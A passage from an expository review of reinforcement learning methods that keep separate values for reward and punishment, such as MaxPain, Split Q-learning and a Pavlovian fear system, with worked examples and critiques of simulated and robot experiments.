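Q+(s, a) ← Q+(s, a) + α [r+ + γ max Q+(s′, a′) − Q+(s, a)]

Q-(s, a) ← Q-(s, a) + α [r- + γ min Q-(s′, a′) − Q-(s, a)]

Since punishments are negative, the min selects the most harmful next action. Q+ is the most reward the agent could expect if it pursued only reward, and Q- is the most punishment it could expect if it pursued only pain. Wang and Uchibe call the second policy "pain-seeking", and the agent learns that policy's value in order to avoid following it.

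When the agent adds these values with equal weights, the total is never higher than the value Q-learning would settle on. The action with the best reward value has, at worst, the worst punishment value, so:

max Q+ + min Q- ≤ max (Q+ + Q-)

Each backup therefore gives a split total no higher than the ordinary one. The difference is large where both a good action and a harmful one are available.

The min backup uses the value of the agent's worst next action, but it still averages over chance. If the floor collapses once in every hundred crossings and each collapse gives a punishment of -10, repeated updates bring the punishment value of crossing to about -0.1. A method that used the worst chance outcome instead of the average would give -10.

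### A ledge and a wide path

Suppose the robot can go left to a narrow ledge or right to a wide path. On the ledge, stepping forward brings +10 and slipping brings -10. Slipping is one of the robot's own actions, such as a sideways step it sometimes takes at random while exploring. On the path, moving forward brings +8 and the only other action brings 0. Each episode ends after the robot's second action. The discount factor is 0.9, and in the rows with errors, the robot takes the wrong action 5% of the time.

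| How the robot calculates value | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | Left |
| One value, with 5% errors | 0.9 × (9.5 − 0.5) = 8.1 | 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84 | Left |
| Q+ plus Q-, with 5% errors | 8.55 − 0.45 = 8.1 | 6.84 + 0 = 6.84 | Left |
| Max and min backups, mixed equally | ½ × 9 − ½ × 9 = 0 | ½ × 7.2 + 0 = 3.6 | Right |

The second and third rows match because both values use the same policy. In the last row, the robot goes right because it could slip on the ledge, however unlikely that is. If p is the error rate, going right has the higher expected return only when:

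8(1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 10p

This requires p to be greater than one sixth, or about 17%. The min backup doesn't use p, so the robot would go right even if it slipped only once in a million crossings.

At an error rate of 5%, going right is the better choice only if the penalty for a fall is more than 38. The min backup would help a designer who set the penalty at 10 when it should have been 50, but it would needlessly reduce reward if 10 was the right penalty.

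The result also depends on what causes the slip. Suppose stepping forward is the robot's only action on the ledge, but ice makes it fall 5% of the time. The average punishment for stepping forward is then -0.5, and the min backup has no worse action to select. With the same error rate on the path, the equally mixed values are 4.05 for left and 3.42 for right, so the robot goes left. It falls as often as in the original example, but the min backup no longer protects it. Whether a split-value learner avoids a danger can therefore depend on whether the designer models the mistake as an action or as a chance outcome.

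A single-value learner can also be cautious. Early in training, a robot that uses Sarsa may choose almost at random and slip half the time. Left is then worth 0 and right 3.6, so the robot learns to prefer the path. It slips less as it explores less, and once it slips less than one sixth of the time, accurate values favour the ledge. An agent that always calculates its values as if it will act at random would keep avoiding the ledge. Laroche and colleagues criticise this method because such an agent would refuse to cross a bridge even after it had learned to walk straight.

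Plain Q-learning has the opposite fault. The best action on the ledge still yields 10 however often the robot slips, so falls never lower the value of going left. With a min backup, one fall is enough to start lowering it. Later safe crossings don't reverse this, because they update only the value of stepping forward. The min backup is useful when falls are rare and serious, but the robot still has to fall once to learn that slipping is harmful.

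The min backup can also make an agent avoid dangers it has no reason to approach. Suppose a series of bad moves could make the robot fall down the stairs, which carries a punishment of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment value is about -19 when the fall is nine moves away, -17 at ten and -16 at eleven. These differences push the robot away from the stairs even when it is working safely at the other end of the corridor. With Okada's discount factor of 0.1, the value is close to zero until the robot is almost at the top step. A designer who uses a min backup therefore has more reason to give punishment a shorter horizon.

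### Mistaking a cancelled reward for a punishment

A second argument for separate values concerns cues that cancel a prediction. Suppose a green light means the robot will receive a parcel worth 1, but a "closed" sign beside the light means there is no parcel. A simple learner gives each cue a weight and adds the weights of the cues it sees. To predict 1 for the light alone and 0 for both together, it gives the light a weight of 1 and the sign a weight of -1. When it sees the sign alone, it therefore predicts a punishment of -1, even though no such punishment has ever happened.

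*Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* proposes learning reward and punishment separately and setting any prediction with the wrong arithmetic sign to zero. The reward learner still gives the sign a weight of -1, but when the sign appears alone, it outputs max(0, -1) = 0. The punishment learner also predicts 0, because no punishment has followed the sign. Without this clipping, two learners would make the same mistake as one. *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (Kobayashi, 2021) uses the same clipping, because a neural network can otherwise output a value with the wrong arithmetic sign.

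A single-value learner can also make the opposite mistake. If a railing cancels the danger of a staircase, the learner may come to predict a reward whenever it sees a railing, even in an empty room. A robot that made this mistake could waste time visiting railings. Animals may sometimes benefit from treating a sign of safety as a reward, and Boureau and Dayan's explanation of how animals learn to escape depends on their doing so.

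Connor and Trappenberg tested the proposal with 50 training examples at a time. Each example contained four cues of varying strength, which predicted a reward, cancelled a reward, predicted a punishment or cancelled a punishment. When few examples contained a cancelling cue stronger than the prediction it cancelled, the single-value learners made large errors on such cases, and the separate learners did much better. Even when half the examples contained such a cue, the single-value learners were generally less accurate.

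The test favoured the separate learners, however, because it generated the correct answers with the same clipping rule that the best of them used. It also had only one step and no actions, so it measured the accuracy of predictions, not the safety of behaviour. A learner that keeps a table could get the answer right by storing the sign alone and the sign with the light as different states. A flexible single-value learner can also get it right with enough examples. Splitting the values helps most when an agent has to generalise from little experience.

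Animal experiments offer some support for clipping. When an animal repeatedly meets a cancelling cue on its own and nothing happens, the cue generally keeps its power to cancel, though not in every study. The simple single-value learner would predict -1, receive 0 and gradually unlearn the cue's weight. The clipped learner already predicts 0, so its error is 0 and the weight stays the same.

### Keeping the sum and the difference

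Keeping two values also preserves their combined size, which measures how much is at stake. A single net value loses this information. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* compares using a sum and a difference to colour vision. The eye's red and green receptors respond to similar wavelengths, with peaks only about 30 nanometres apart, so their signals overlap heavily. Converting them into a sum and a difference reduces the duplication. The same conversion could help a brain whose reward and punishment signals are nearly mirror images.

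The conversion doesn't require a separate chemical for each value. Serotonin neurons can also take up and release dopamine, and dopamine neurons can do the same with serotonin. Suppose dopamine carries 80% of the reward error and 20% of the punishment error, and serotonin carries the reverse. If the reward error is 10 and the punishment error is 5, dopamine carries 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and serotonin carries 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. A cell that responds to both chemicals can recover the original errors. If each chemical carried 50% of each error, both would carry 7.5, and no cell could separate the two errors. The proposal explains how dopamine could reflect both reward and punishment while the brain keeps separate values, but there is little direct evidence for it.

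Okada uses the sum to control exploration. Punishments are positive numbers in this method, and the robot calculates two quantities from its prediction errors:

utility = δ(reward) − δ(punishment)

interest = |δ(reward)| + |δ(punishment)|

Utility changes the robot's preference for the action it has just taken, while interest sets how randomly it chooses. If a place brings an unexpected reward of 10 and an unexpected punishment of 10, utility is 0 but interest is 20. A split-value robot would then act more randomly and learn more about the place, while a single-value learner would have no error and so no signal to explore.

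Okada tested the method on a robot 60 centimetres wide that had to cross an office. It could take a long, wide route or a shortcut through a gap about 95 centimetres wide. The robot earned a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each collision and 0.01 for each move. Training used sensor readings that a robot had collected in a real office. The single-value learner soon took the wide route at least 95% of the time. The split-value learner tried both routes about equally at first and later settled on the shortcut, which earned more reward per step. Okada then transferred what the split-value learner had learned to a real robot, which reached the goal by the shortcut in seven of ten attempts and collided in the other three.

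In this case, separate values led to more risk. The split-value learner gave little weight to distant collisions and explored more where its errors were large. Late in training, it reached the goal 80 to 90% of the time, compared with about 90% for the single-value learner. Because Okada changed the discount factor and the exploration rule together, the experiment can't show which made the robot take the shortcut.

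### Combining values learned for different goals

Animals have to pursue several rewards whose importance changes. A thirsty animal should value water more than food, and a hungry one should do the reverse. Storing a separate value for each reward would let an animal adjust its priorities without relearning everything. Mahajan and Seymour (2025) show in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that this works only if the values combine correctly.

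They consider a choice between two paths that lead to different amounts of two juices, which count equally. The true values are 3.5 for the left path and 4.5 for the right. When Q-learning learns a separate value for each juice, the combined values are 5 and 5, so the agent is indifferent. This would happen if, for example, each unit of juice were worth 0.5, the left path ended in a choice between 7 units of the first juice and 3 of the second, and the right path ended in a choice between 1 unit of the first and 9 of the second. Q-learning calculates each juice's value as if the agent will choose that juice, so the total counts both, although the agent can drink only one.

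Sarsa avoids this double counting, but its values depend on what the agent currently does. While the agent pursues the second juice, its value estimate for the first juice becomes less accurate, and the agent has to relearn it when the first juice becomes important again. Designers therefore have to choose between values that add up correctly and values that remain useful after priorities change.

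Mahajan and Seymour propose replacing the max with a soft maximum, which gives most weight to the best action but also counts the others. They also add a penalty for departing from a default policy. If the agent combines its rewards with a similar formula, the separately learned values combine exactly:

Q(combined) = τ log [w1 exp(Q1/τ) + w2 exp(Q2/τ)]

Here w1 and w2 are the weights of the two rewards, and τ controls how soft the maximum is. The test was a simulated four-room maze with three goals, where the important goal changed every 1,000 episodes. The agent with separate soft values collected more reward than the alternatives and returned to old goals faster.

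This formula is less suitable for combining reward with punishment. With equal weights and τ = 1, values of +10 and -10 combine to about 9.3, whereas their sum is 0, because the soft maximum gives the larger value most of the influence and the danger almost none. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their formula has a different objective from a weighted sum, and that it can fit people's choices poorly when they are asked to maximise such a sum. A second version that adds the values is only close to optimal, but it may be better when a loss should still count alongside a gain.

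They also show that two values can be useful even when both learn from the same outcomes. In a simulation of a mouse exploring a new object, one value started neutral and the other started negative near the object. The simulated mouse gave the negative value more weight when it had more evidence of a threat. It approached and retreated repeatedly, as real mice do. Its prediction of threat was high only during retreats, as dopamine is in the tail of the striatum. With the negative value alone, the prediction was high during approaches too. This suggests that some differences between dopamine signals could reflect different starting expectations rather than separate channels for reward and punishment.

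### Two signals for one signed quantity

These arguments show what separate values could do, but not that a brain needs them. Dopamine and serotonin could still be two parts of one signed quantity, just as deposits and withdrawals change a single bank balance.

A single value is also useful because an animal cannot go left for the reward and right for safety at the same time. Mahajan and Seymour agree that the brain needs one final number to guide a choice. The disagreement is about whether the brain learns that number directly or calculates it from separate values.

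Mixed feelings don't show that the brain assigns both a reward value and a punishment value to the same thought. Someone who can't decide whether to swim in the sea may be switching between a thought of cool water and a thought of jellyfish. Each thought could have a single signed value, positive for the water and negative for the jellyfish.

If both values followed the same learning rule, experimenters could not use ordinary choices to distinguish them from one signed quantity. With a min backup, the choices could differ. Suppose people can enter a room where one button pays money, and experimenters add a second button that gives a shock. If people never press the shock button, a single-value learner with accurate values should be as willing to enter as before, while a learner with a min backup should become less willing as the shock gets stronger. The experimenters would also have to measure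 how often people press the shock button, since avoiding the room could be a sensible response to the risk of pressing it by accident.

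## Experiments with simulated agents in small worlds

In 2017 Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain, which combines a max backup for reward with a min backup for punishment, on two standard problems. One was a grid world, in which the agent moves one square at a time. The other was a delayed version of mountain car, in which a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent scaled its two values before combining them in one policy. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* reports that MaxPain improved performance on these problems, with substantially better early exploration and learning and much safer behavior.

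In *Pain*, Seymour describes the problem of assigning blame, which any such learner faces. If pain follows a series of five actions, the learner has to work out which of them was the mistake.

Max and min backups give different values to the moves that lead up to a punishment. Suppose a delivery robot passes five junctions on its way to a flight of stairs. At each junction it can go on or turn off into a safe, empty room, and if it goes on at the fifth, it falls and receives a punishment of 10. A max backup values each move as if the robot will turn off at the next junction, so only the fifth move onward gets a negative value. A min backup values each move as if the robot will keep going. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five moves then get values of about -6.6, -7.3, -8.1, -9 and -10, so going on already has a negative value at the first junction.

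The max backup is right for a robot that never makes mistakes. A beginner that chooses at random at every junction sometimes falls, but the average discounted punishment for its first move is only about -0.4, so the min backup exaggerates the danger sixteenfold. The advantage of the min backup is that the robot starts to turn away while it still has room for several mistakes.

Wang and Uchibe also attribute the sharp spread of warnings more to the min backup than to the split between reward and punishment values. But in 2024, *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* still listed as unresolved how the min backup interacts with the policy the agent gets by reversing its pain-seeking policy.

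### Pessimism with a single value

Unlike Q-learning, MaxPain stores two values, uses a min backup, and has a mixing weight that can make punishment count for more. Any of these differences could make it safer, so beating plain Q-learning doesn't show that the agent needed two values.

One useful control is β-pessimistic Q-learning, which *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes. It has a single value, but its backup lies between the best case and the worst:

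V(s′) = (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)

At β = 0 this is Q-learning, and at β = 1 it considers only the worst next action. In the earlier choice between a narrow ledge and a wide path, β = ½ gives 0 for the ledge and 3.6 for the path, the same values that MaxPain gave with equal mixing. An experiment with such short routes could not distinguish the two agents, and the single-value agent would be just as safe.

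They do differ on longer routes. The table shows the value of the first of five moves when the last move brings a punishment or a reward of 10 and every other choice along the way brings neither.

| Learner | Punishment at the end | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 6.6 |
| One value, β = ½ | -0.4 | 0.4 |
| Max and min backups, mixed equally | -3.3 | 3.3 |

The β-pessimistic learner halves the value at every junction as well as discounting it, so distant rewards and dangers both fade quickly. MaxPain applies its mixing weight only once, when it chooses an action, so distant rewards and dangers can still affect its values at the start. Keeping two values gives this advantage only when combined with different backups, because two values that both used the β = ½ backup would fade just as fast.

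The simplest control is a single-value learner with a larger penalty. A larger penalty would not help Q-learning on the ledge, because Q-learning ignores slips, but a large enough one would make Sarsa prefer the path. A fair test would therefore compare MaxPain with Sarsa and tune MaxPain's mixing weight and Sarsa's penalty equally carefully. Otherwise MaxPain would have an extra setting that the designer can fit to the task.

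The test would also have to measure harm and reward together, because any agent can avoid falling by staying still. It should compare how often each agent falls while collecting the same number of parcels.

### When the environment changes

*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) reports grid-world experiments in which agents with separate max and min backups outperformed single-value agents when conditions changed. The paper attributes this to the agents' ability to increase and decrease learned values at the same time without interference, which let them collect rewards efficiently and avoid punishments.

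Splitting a value changes nothing by itself, so the addition alone cannot cause the interference. But a max backup makes an agent learn good news quickly and bad news slowly, and a min backup does the opposite.

Suppose a room has four doors with food worth 10 behind each. Shocks worth -10 then replace the food behind all four, and later the food returns. The table shows the value of entering the room, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1, so one visit to a door is enough to learn what is behind it.

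| What the agent has found | One value, max backup | One value, min backup | Two values, max and min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food behind every door | 9 | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| First shock | 9 | -9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Shocks behind every door | -9 | -9 | 0 − 9 = -9 |
| First food after it returns | 9 | -9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Food behind every door again | 9 | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

After the first shock, the max backup still gives the room its full value because the agent hasn't yet found out about the other three doors. When the food returns, the min backup keeps the room's value at -9 until the agent has retried every door. An agent with that value would normally avoid the room and never learn that the food is back. The learner with two values responds both to the first shock and to the first sign that the food has returned.

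A learner with a single β-pessimistic value and β = ½ would produce the same totals in every row, but after the first shock it would store the room as 0, the same as an empty room. The split-value learner stores 9 and -9, so it can revalue the room without returning to it.

*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* describes a mood-like mechanism that shifts the balance between the reward and punishment systems so that the agent adapts rapidly. In the four-door example, punishment might count twice in a low mood, making the room worth 9 − 18 = −9, and half in a good mood, making it worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Changing the weight is useful here only because the two values are kept separate, since a single combined value of 0 would stay at 0 whatever number multiplied it.

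Shifting the weight also gives the agent another way to track its surroundings. An experimenter could test how much of the agent's advantage comes from having two values by comparing it with a single-value learner that also adapts, for example by raising its step size when its prediction errors grow. That learner would still need new experience to correct each value, whereas a change of mood affects every state immediately. But if a single shock in one room lowers the mood, the agent may avoid safe rooms as well.

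### Split Q-learning and simulated disorders

Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Story of Two Streams*, built a split-value learner so that one model could imitate many human biases in processing gains and losses, including those that researchers link to mental and neurological disorders. Their algorithm, Split Q-learning, takes the action with the highest sum of Q+ and Q-. It uses a max backup for both, so it predicts punishment as if the agent will take the least harmful next action, whereas MaxPain assumes the most harmful one.

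Four parameters set the biases, two for each value. The update for reward is:

Q+(s, a) ← λ+ Q+(s, a) + α [w+ r+ + γ max Q+(s′, a′) − Q+(s, a)]

The update for punishment has the same form, with λ- and w-. The parameter w sets the weight of new feedback, and λ sets how much of the old value the agent keeps. The standard version sets all four parameters to 1. The table gives the settings for the disorders, leaving out a small random variation.

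| Imitated condition | λ+ | w+ | λ- | w- | Intended bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Remembers gains longer than losses |
| ADHD | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Forgets both quickly |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Forgets both even faster |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Responds weakly to gains, remembers losses |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Exaggerates gains |
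| Parkinson's disease | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | Exaggerates losses |

Lin and colleagues say they don't claim that these settings capture every aspect of the disorders. The Parkinson's setting rests on the 2004 finding that patients off medication learn better from bad outcomes, but Grogan and colleagues later failed to reproduce it.

Forgetting also has a stronger effect than the table suggests, because in these experiments the step size α shrinks with each visit, to about 0.025 after 100 visits, while λ stays the same. If an action always brings 10 and ends the episode, an agent with λ+ = 0.5 loses half its stored value at every update and gains back very little. By the hundredth visit, the value it gives the action has fallen to about 0.5.

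In the first test, the agent chose left or right and received draws from one of two distributions. Each distribution had two peaks, which could lie among the gains or the losses. Lin and colleagues show an example in which Split Q-learning learned fastest and scored highest. But when they generated 100 games at random, ordinary Q-learning beat standard Split Q-learning in 63 and lost in 37. It also beat every disorder variant, by margins from 72–28 against the ADHD version to 94–6 against the dementia version.

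MaxPain beat standard Split Q-learning by 74 to 26 in the same games and Q-learning by 53 to 47, a margin small enough to be chance. The min backup can hardly explain these results because, as Lin and colleagues describe the game, the player makes only one choice, at the start. After that, only one action is available, so the highest and lowest action values are the same. By the same logic, standard Split Q-learning should have behaved exactly like Q-learning. If it had, a result as lopsided as 63 to 37 would occur only about once in a hundred times. The agents probably differed in some detail of how they processed the draws, so these win rates are weak evidence about any of the designs.

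The second test was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Each card from the two bad decks wins 100 but loses 125 on average, while each card from the two good decks wins 50 and loses 25 on average. Split-value agents received the win and the loss as separate numbers, while ordinary Q-learning received their sum. Over 500 cards, the chronic pain version scored highest under one set of payoffs, with about 1,146, and the Parkinson's version scored highest under another, with about 1,129. These two versions took the top two places in both cases. An agent that always drew from the good decks would score 12,500 on average, so unless the reported scores use a different scale, none of the agents learned the task well.

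Weighting losses more heavily is enough to explain why the Parkinson's version succeeds. Counting losses double changes the average result of a bad deck from -25 to -150 and of a good deck from 25 to 0, which widens the gap between them. Multiplying losses by 100 widens it much further. Each card is a separate choice with nothing to plan for, so a single-value learner that multiplied losses by 100 before adding them to gains, and forgot at the same rate, would make essentially the same choices. Lin and colleagues did not include such a learner.

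The chronic pain result also fits the clinical evidence poorly. Lin and colleagues present it as consistent with how patients behave, but they also cite research in which people with chronic pain drew from the bad decks more often than healthy people did.

### Pac-Man and the cost of hiding

Pac-Man is a better test of planning because the agent has to choose a direction repeatedly. In the version Lin and colleagues used, the agent received a reward of 10 for eating a dot, 200 for eating a vulnerable ghost, and 500 for clearing the maze. It received a penalty of 1 for each step and 500 for touching a dangerous ghost, which also ended the game.

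The agents played 1,000 games under each of four conditions. In one, the rules stayed fixed. In the other three, the program could switch off the gains or losses, multiply them by 100 or reverse their sign. Every ten games, it decided again whether to change the gains and whether to change the losses, each with a probability of one half.

Standard Split Q-learning had higher average final scores than Q-learning in all four conditions. It used no min backup and gave punishment no extra weight, so the gain must have come from the split, or from the separate max backups that the split allows. This is some of the best evidence that two values can help even without worst-case predictions. But it does not support MaxPain's explanation, because separate max backups make an agent more optimistic, as in the earlier example of the room with two doors.

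Lin and colleagues report that MaxPain performed poorly in Pac-Man. However, they describe it as choosing both the best and the worst next action by the combined value, rather than by Q+ and Q- separately, so they may have tested a different algorithm from the one described earlier. *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* compares its own model with Sarsa and with a slightly modified MaxPain that learns values for states and adds them with weights. Results for one version of MaxPain may not hold for another.

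Several of the disorder variants did even better than standard Split Q-learning when gains and losses could change sign. Lin and colleagues highlight the ADHD version. An agent that forgets quickly has less to unlearn when a reward becomes a punishment. But the ADHD version forgets gains and losses at the same rate, so a single-value learner could forget in the same way. Without a comparison to such a learner, the ADHD version's advantage is little evidence that learning separate values helps.

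The scores also measured reward rather than harm. Touching a ghost lowers the score, but the chronic pain version shows that an agent can avoid ghosts and still score badly. In a video, it stayed in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored the dots beside it, while the penalty for each step added up to a very negative score. It might have ranked among the best on survival. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing survival time with score in future work.

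### How the shape of a punishment affects learning

In all these experiments, the designer has to decide how large a punishment should be and when it should start. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter varied when punishment started. They simulated an arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The arm received a reward if it brought its hand within 10 millimetres of a target in at most ten moves.

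Bending a joint too far can damage it, so the researchers treated the outermost tenth at each end of its range as a danger zone. They tried four punishments. The first applied only at the limit of the range, and the second grew steadily as the joint moved through the zone. The other two followed exponential curves, one starting abruptly at the edge of the zone and the other more smoothly. The agent added the punishment to the reward, so it was a single-value learner. The damage scores below add up how far the joints went into the danger zone.

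| Punishment | Final distance from target | Damage score during learning | Damage score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 mm | 95 | 3.9 |
| Only at the limit | 36 mm | 91 | 3.2 |
| Steady increase | 33 mm | 119 | 4.2 |
| Abrupt curve | 36 mm | 143 | 4.9 |
| Smooth curve | 24 mm | 136 | 1.7 |

After training, the arm that learned with the smooth curve had the lowest error and less than half the damage score of the arm without punishment. During learning, however, its damage score was 42% higher than without punishment. A design that is safer after learning can therefore be more dangerous during it. The differences after learning are less certain, because Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall from the arm without punishment. The damage scores for different curves may also not be strictly comparable, because the same four curves define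 how dangerous each position is.

Punishment probably increased the risk of damage because it slowed learning, so the arm made clumsy movements for longer. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues blame the loss of information when reward and punishment are combined into one number. Another possible explanation is their learning algorithm. Like OpAL, it has a critic and an actor, but it changes the actor only when the prediction error is positive, so a bad outcome never directly makes the actor less likely to repeat a movement. Punishment can only lower the critic's predictions and cancel some of the positive errors that the actor learns from. An algorithm that also learned from negative errors might have performed better with the same single number.

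The researchers also tried telling the agent about danger without punishing it. They gave the neural networks an extra input for each joint, a sort of artificial sense of pain, that grew as the joint approached its limit. With the two exponential curves, damage scores during learning were 92 and 88. Both were about 35% lower than when the same curves served as punishments, and slightly lower than for the arm with neither the input nor the punishment. Giving the agent both had mixed results. These agents still had one value, so better information about the state may provide at least some of the benefit that researchers hope to get from separate values.

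Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tuned their agents more thoroughly than usual. For each condition, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best settings, to test 32 candidates per generation for 50 generations. The algorithm selected candidates only by how close the trained arm got to its targets. Selecting for the lowest damage during learning might have led to different settings and a different best curve.

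Tuning matters because one favourable setting can reverse a result. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* describes an earlier experiment in which Tamosiunaite and colleagues also trained an arm to reach, and punishing it when a joint hit its limit seemed to speed up learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect this was a "lucky" case, since the earlier team used only one starting position and one target at a time and did not search systematically for good settings. A split-value learner that beats a single-value one in one maze with one penalty could be lucky in the same way. Ruling this out would require testing it in many mazes against a single-value learner tuned for low harm during learning, which neither Lin and colleagues nor Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tried.

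## A separate fear system, simulated and then tested on people

The agents in these simulations either merged reward and punishment into one value or learned the two separately. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, a 2025 study by Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour, describes an agent that learns an ordinary value combining reward and punishment, plus a second value from punishment alone. The second value works like fear and pushes the agent to withdraw. The researchers simulated this agent and then tested whether the same model could explain people's choices.

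The design relies on the difference between instrumental and Pavlovian learning. Mahajan illustrates it with a 1969 experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key they associated with food, even though the experimenters withheld the food whenever the birds pecked. Birds that had learned only which actions bring food would have stopped. Since built-in responses can be this harmful, Mahajan asks whether they are just left over from evolution or help keep animals safe.

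### Two learners and one choice

The instrumental learner uses ordinary Q-learning, so its value Q(s, a) mixes reward and punishment. The fear learner receives only the size of the punishment, p = −min(r, 0), so feedback of -0.1 gives p = 0.1 and a reward gives 0. It learns a fear value F for each state:

F(s) ← F(s) + α [p + γ F(s′) − F(s)]

This update has no max or min. F predicts the punishment that follows from the agent's actual behaviour, whereas MaxPain predicts the worst case. To choose, the agent scores each action:

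score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω F(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

The agent picks actions with higher scores more often. The mixing weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot is near a flight of stairs, where continuing has a Q-value of 1, backing away has one of 0.7, and the fear value is 0.5.

| Fear weight ω | Score for going on | Score for backing away |
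|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Punishment counts twice in this model, once in Q and once in F. The agent is a single-value learner with an extra memory of harm that affects behaviour by a separate route. It has no separate value for reward, so it differs from a split-value learner, which has Q+ and Q-.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues call this memory "un-erasable". Rewards can't erase it, because they never enter F, but uneventful visits can. With a step size of 0.1, a state's fear value falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 after ten visits in which nothing painful happens and the robot moves to a state with no fear. People may hold on to fear for longer. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Their avoidance declined over time but was still strong at the end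 of 324 trials without a shock.

The agent also needs to know which actions count as withdrawal. To identify them, the researchers first trained an agent in the same environment with only punishments, starting from random positions. One of the study's reviewers objected that an agent would have to encounter a vast amount of danger before it learned to avoid any. The researchers replied that the pre-training stands in for evolution. That may be reasonable for an animal, but a robot trained this way would undergo the harm that withdrawal is meant to prevent, such as falling down stairs. In their reply to the first round of reviews, the researchers also describe a version that skipped pre-training and learned a punishment value for each action as it went along. It incurred about as much pain and took about as many steps as the pre-trained version.

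### Surprise sets the weight

A fixed ω makes the agent equally fearful on its first day and its thousandth. The researchers also tried a flexible weight that depends on recent surprise, measured by the size of the instrumental learner's prediction errors:

Ω ← Ω + η (|δ| − Ω)

ω = min(κ Ω, 1)

Ω is a running average of surprise, which psychologists call Pearce-Hall associability. The step size η sets how quickly Ω changes, and κ converts Ω into the fear system's weight. In the first simulation, η was 0.06 and κ was 6.5, so an average surprise of 0.05 gives a fear weight of about 0.33, and anything above about 0.15 gives the fear system complete control. As the agent learns what to expect, its prediction errors shrink and control shifts to instrumental learning.

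The formula doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so finding the goal for the first time can make the agent more cautious than getting hurt does. Starting from Ω = 0, an unexpected pain of 0.1 raises the fear weight by about 0.04, while an unexpected reward of 1 raises it by 0.39.

Ω is also a single number for the whole environment, so a surprise in one room increases the influence of fear in every room. Mahajan contrasts this with a 2013 method by Gehring and Precup, which tracks surprise separately for each action in each state and gives predictable actions a bonus. An agent using that method could avoid one unpredictable room without becoming more cautious elsewhere.

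### Less pain but slower learning

In the main simulation, the agent had to cross a grid from the top right corner to the bottom left. Reaching the goal brought a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while certain squares brought a punishment of 0.1. One move in ten, at random, sent the agent sideways. Each agent played 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by the total pain during learning and efficiency by the total number of steps.

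When the weight on fear was fixed, higher weights up to 0.5 led to less pain but more steps. At 0.9, the agent took a long time to reach the goal and kept getting hurt on the way. The scoring rule helps explain this, because at 0.9 it shrinks the differences between Q-values to a tenth of their normal size, so the agent's choices depend much less on where the goal is.

The flexible agent was almost as safe as the safest of the three fixed-weight agents, which had a weight of 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps. Its fear weight fell during learning but settled at 0.42 because the random sideways moves kept producing unexpected outcomes.

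That final weight is close to 0.5, and the other fixed settings were 0.1 and 0.9. A fixed weight of 0.4 might have captured some of the flexible agent's advantage. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers tuned κ and the surprise learning rate in each environment to maximise 1 / (pain² + steps²), with pain and steps measured relative to the worst agent. They say this supports only the claim that some settings ease the trade-off, although nearby settings also worked.

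Flexibility was more clearly useful when the environment changed. In another simulation, the researchers moved the goal from the bottom left corner to the bottom right after 500 episodes. The flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 stuck more to its old behaviour. The flexible agent had an advantage because an unexpected change creates surprise, and the weight can fall again once the agent has learned the new layout.

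### Rewards that a fearful agent doesn't find

Fear can also stop an agent from discovering a larger reward. The researchers tested fixed weights in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. To reach the larger reward, the agent had to cross painful squares with penalties totaling at least 0.5. After discounting, the right side was only slightly better, and an agent without fear went to each side about equally often.

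As the fear weight increased, the agent chose the smaller reward more often and learned less about the squares leading to the larger one. Fear doesn't change Q directly, but it changes which squares the agent visits, and Q improves only for those squares. A few painful early experiences can therefore leave the agent with an inaccurate estimate of a route whose reward would have outweighed the pain.

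A second environment had three routes to the goal, with different amounts of pain. Fixed weights up to 0.7 reduced pain there, compared with up to 0.5 in the first grid. Above 0.7, both pain and the number of steps could rise. At 0.9 the agent spent more time on the longest route, which was free of pain, and information about the goal spread poorly through its values. The best fixed weight therefore depends on the environment. The flexible rule also needs tuning, because the researchers had to choose κ for each environment.

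They found the same trade-off in a maze with painful walls, taken from the original MaxPain experiments, and in a grid with a moving predator. Touching the predator gave a punishment of 1 and ended the episode.

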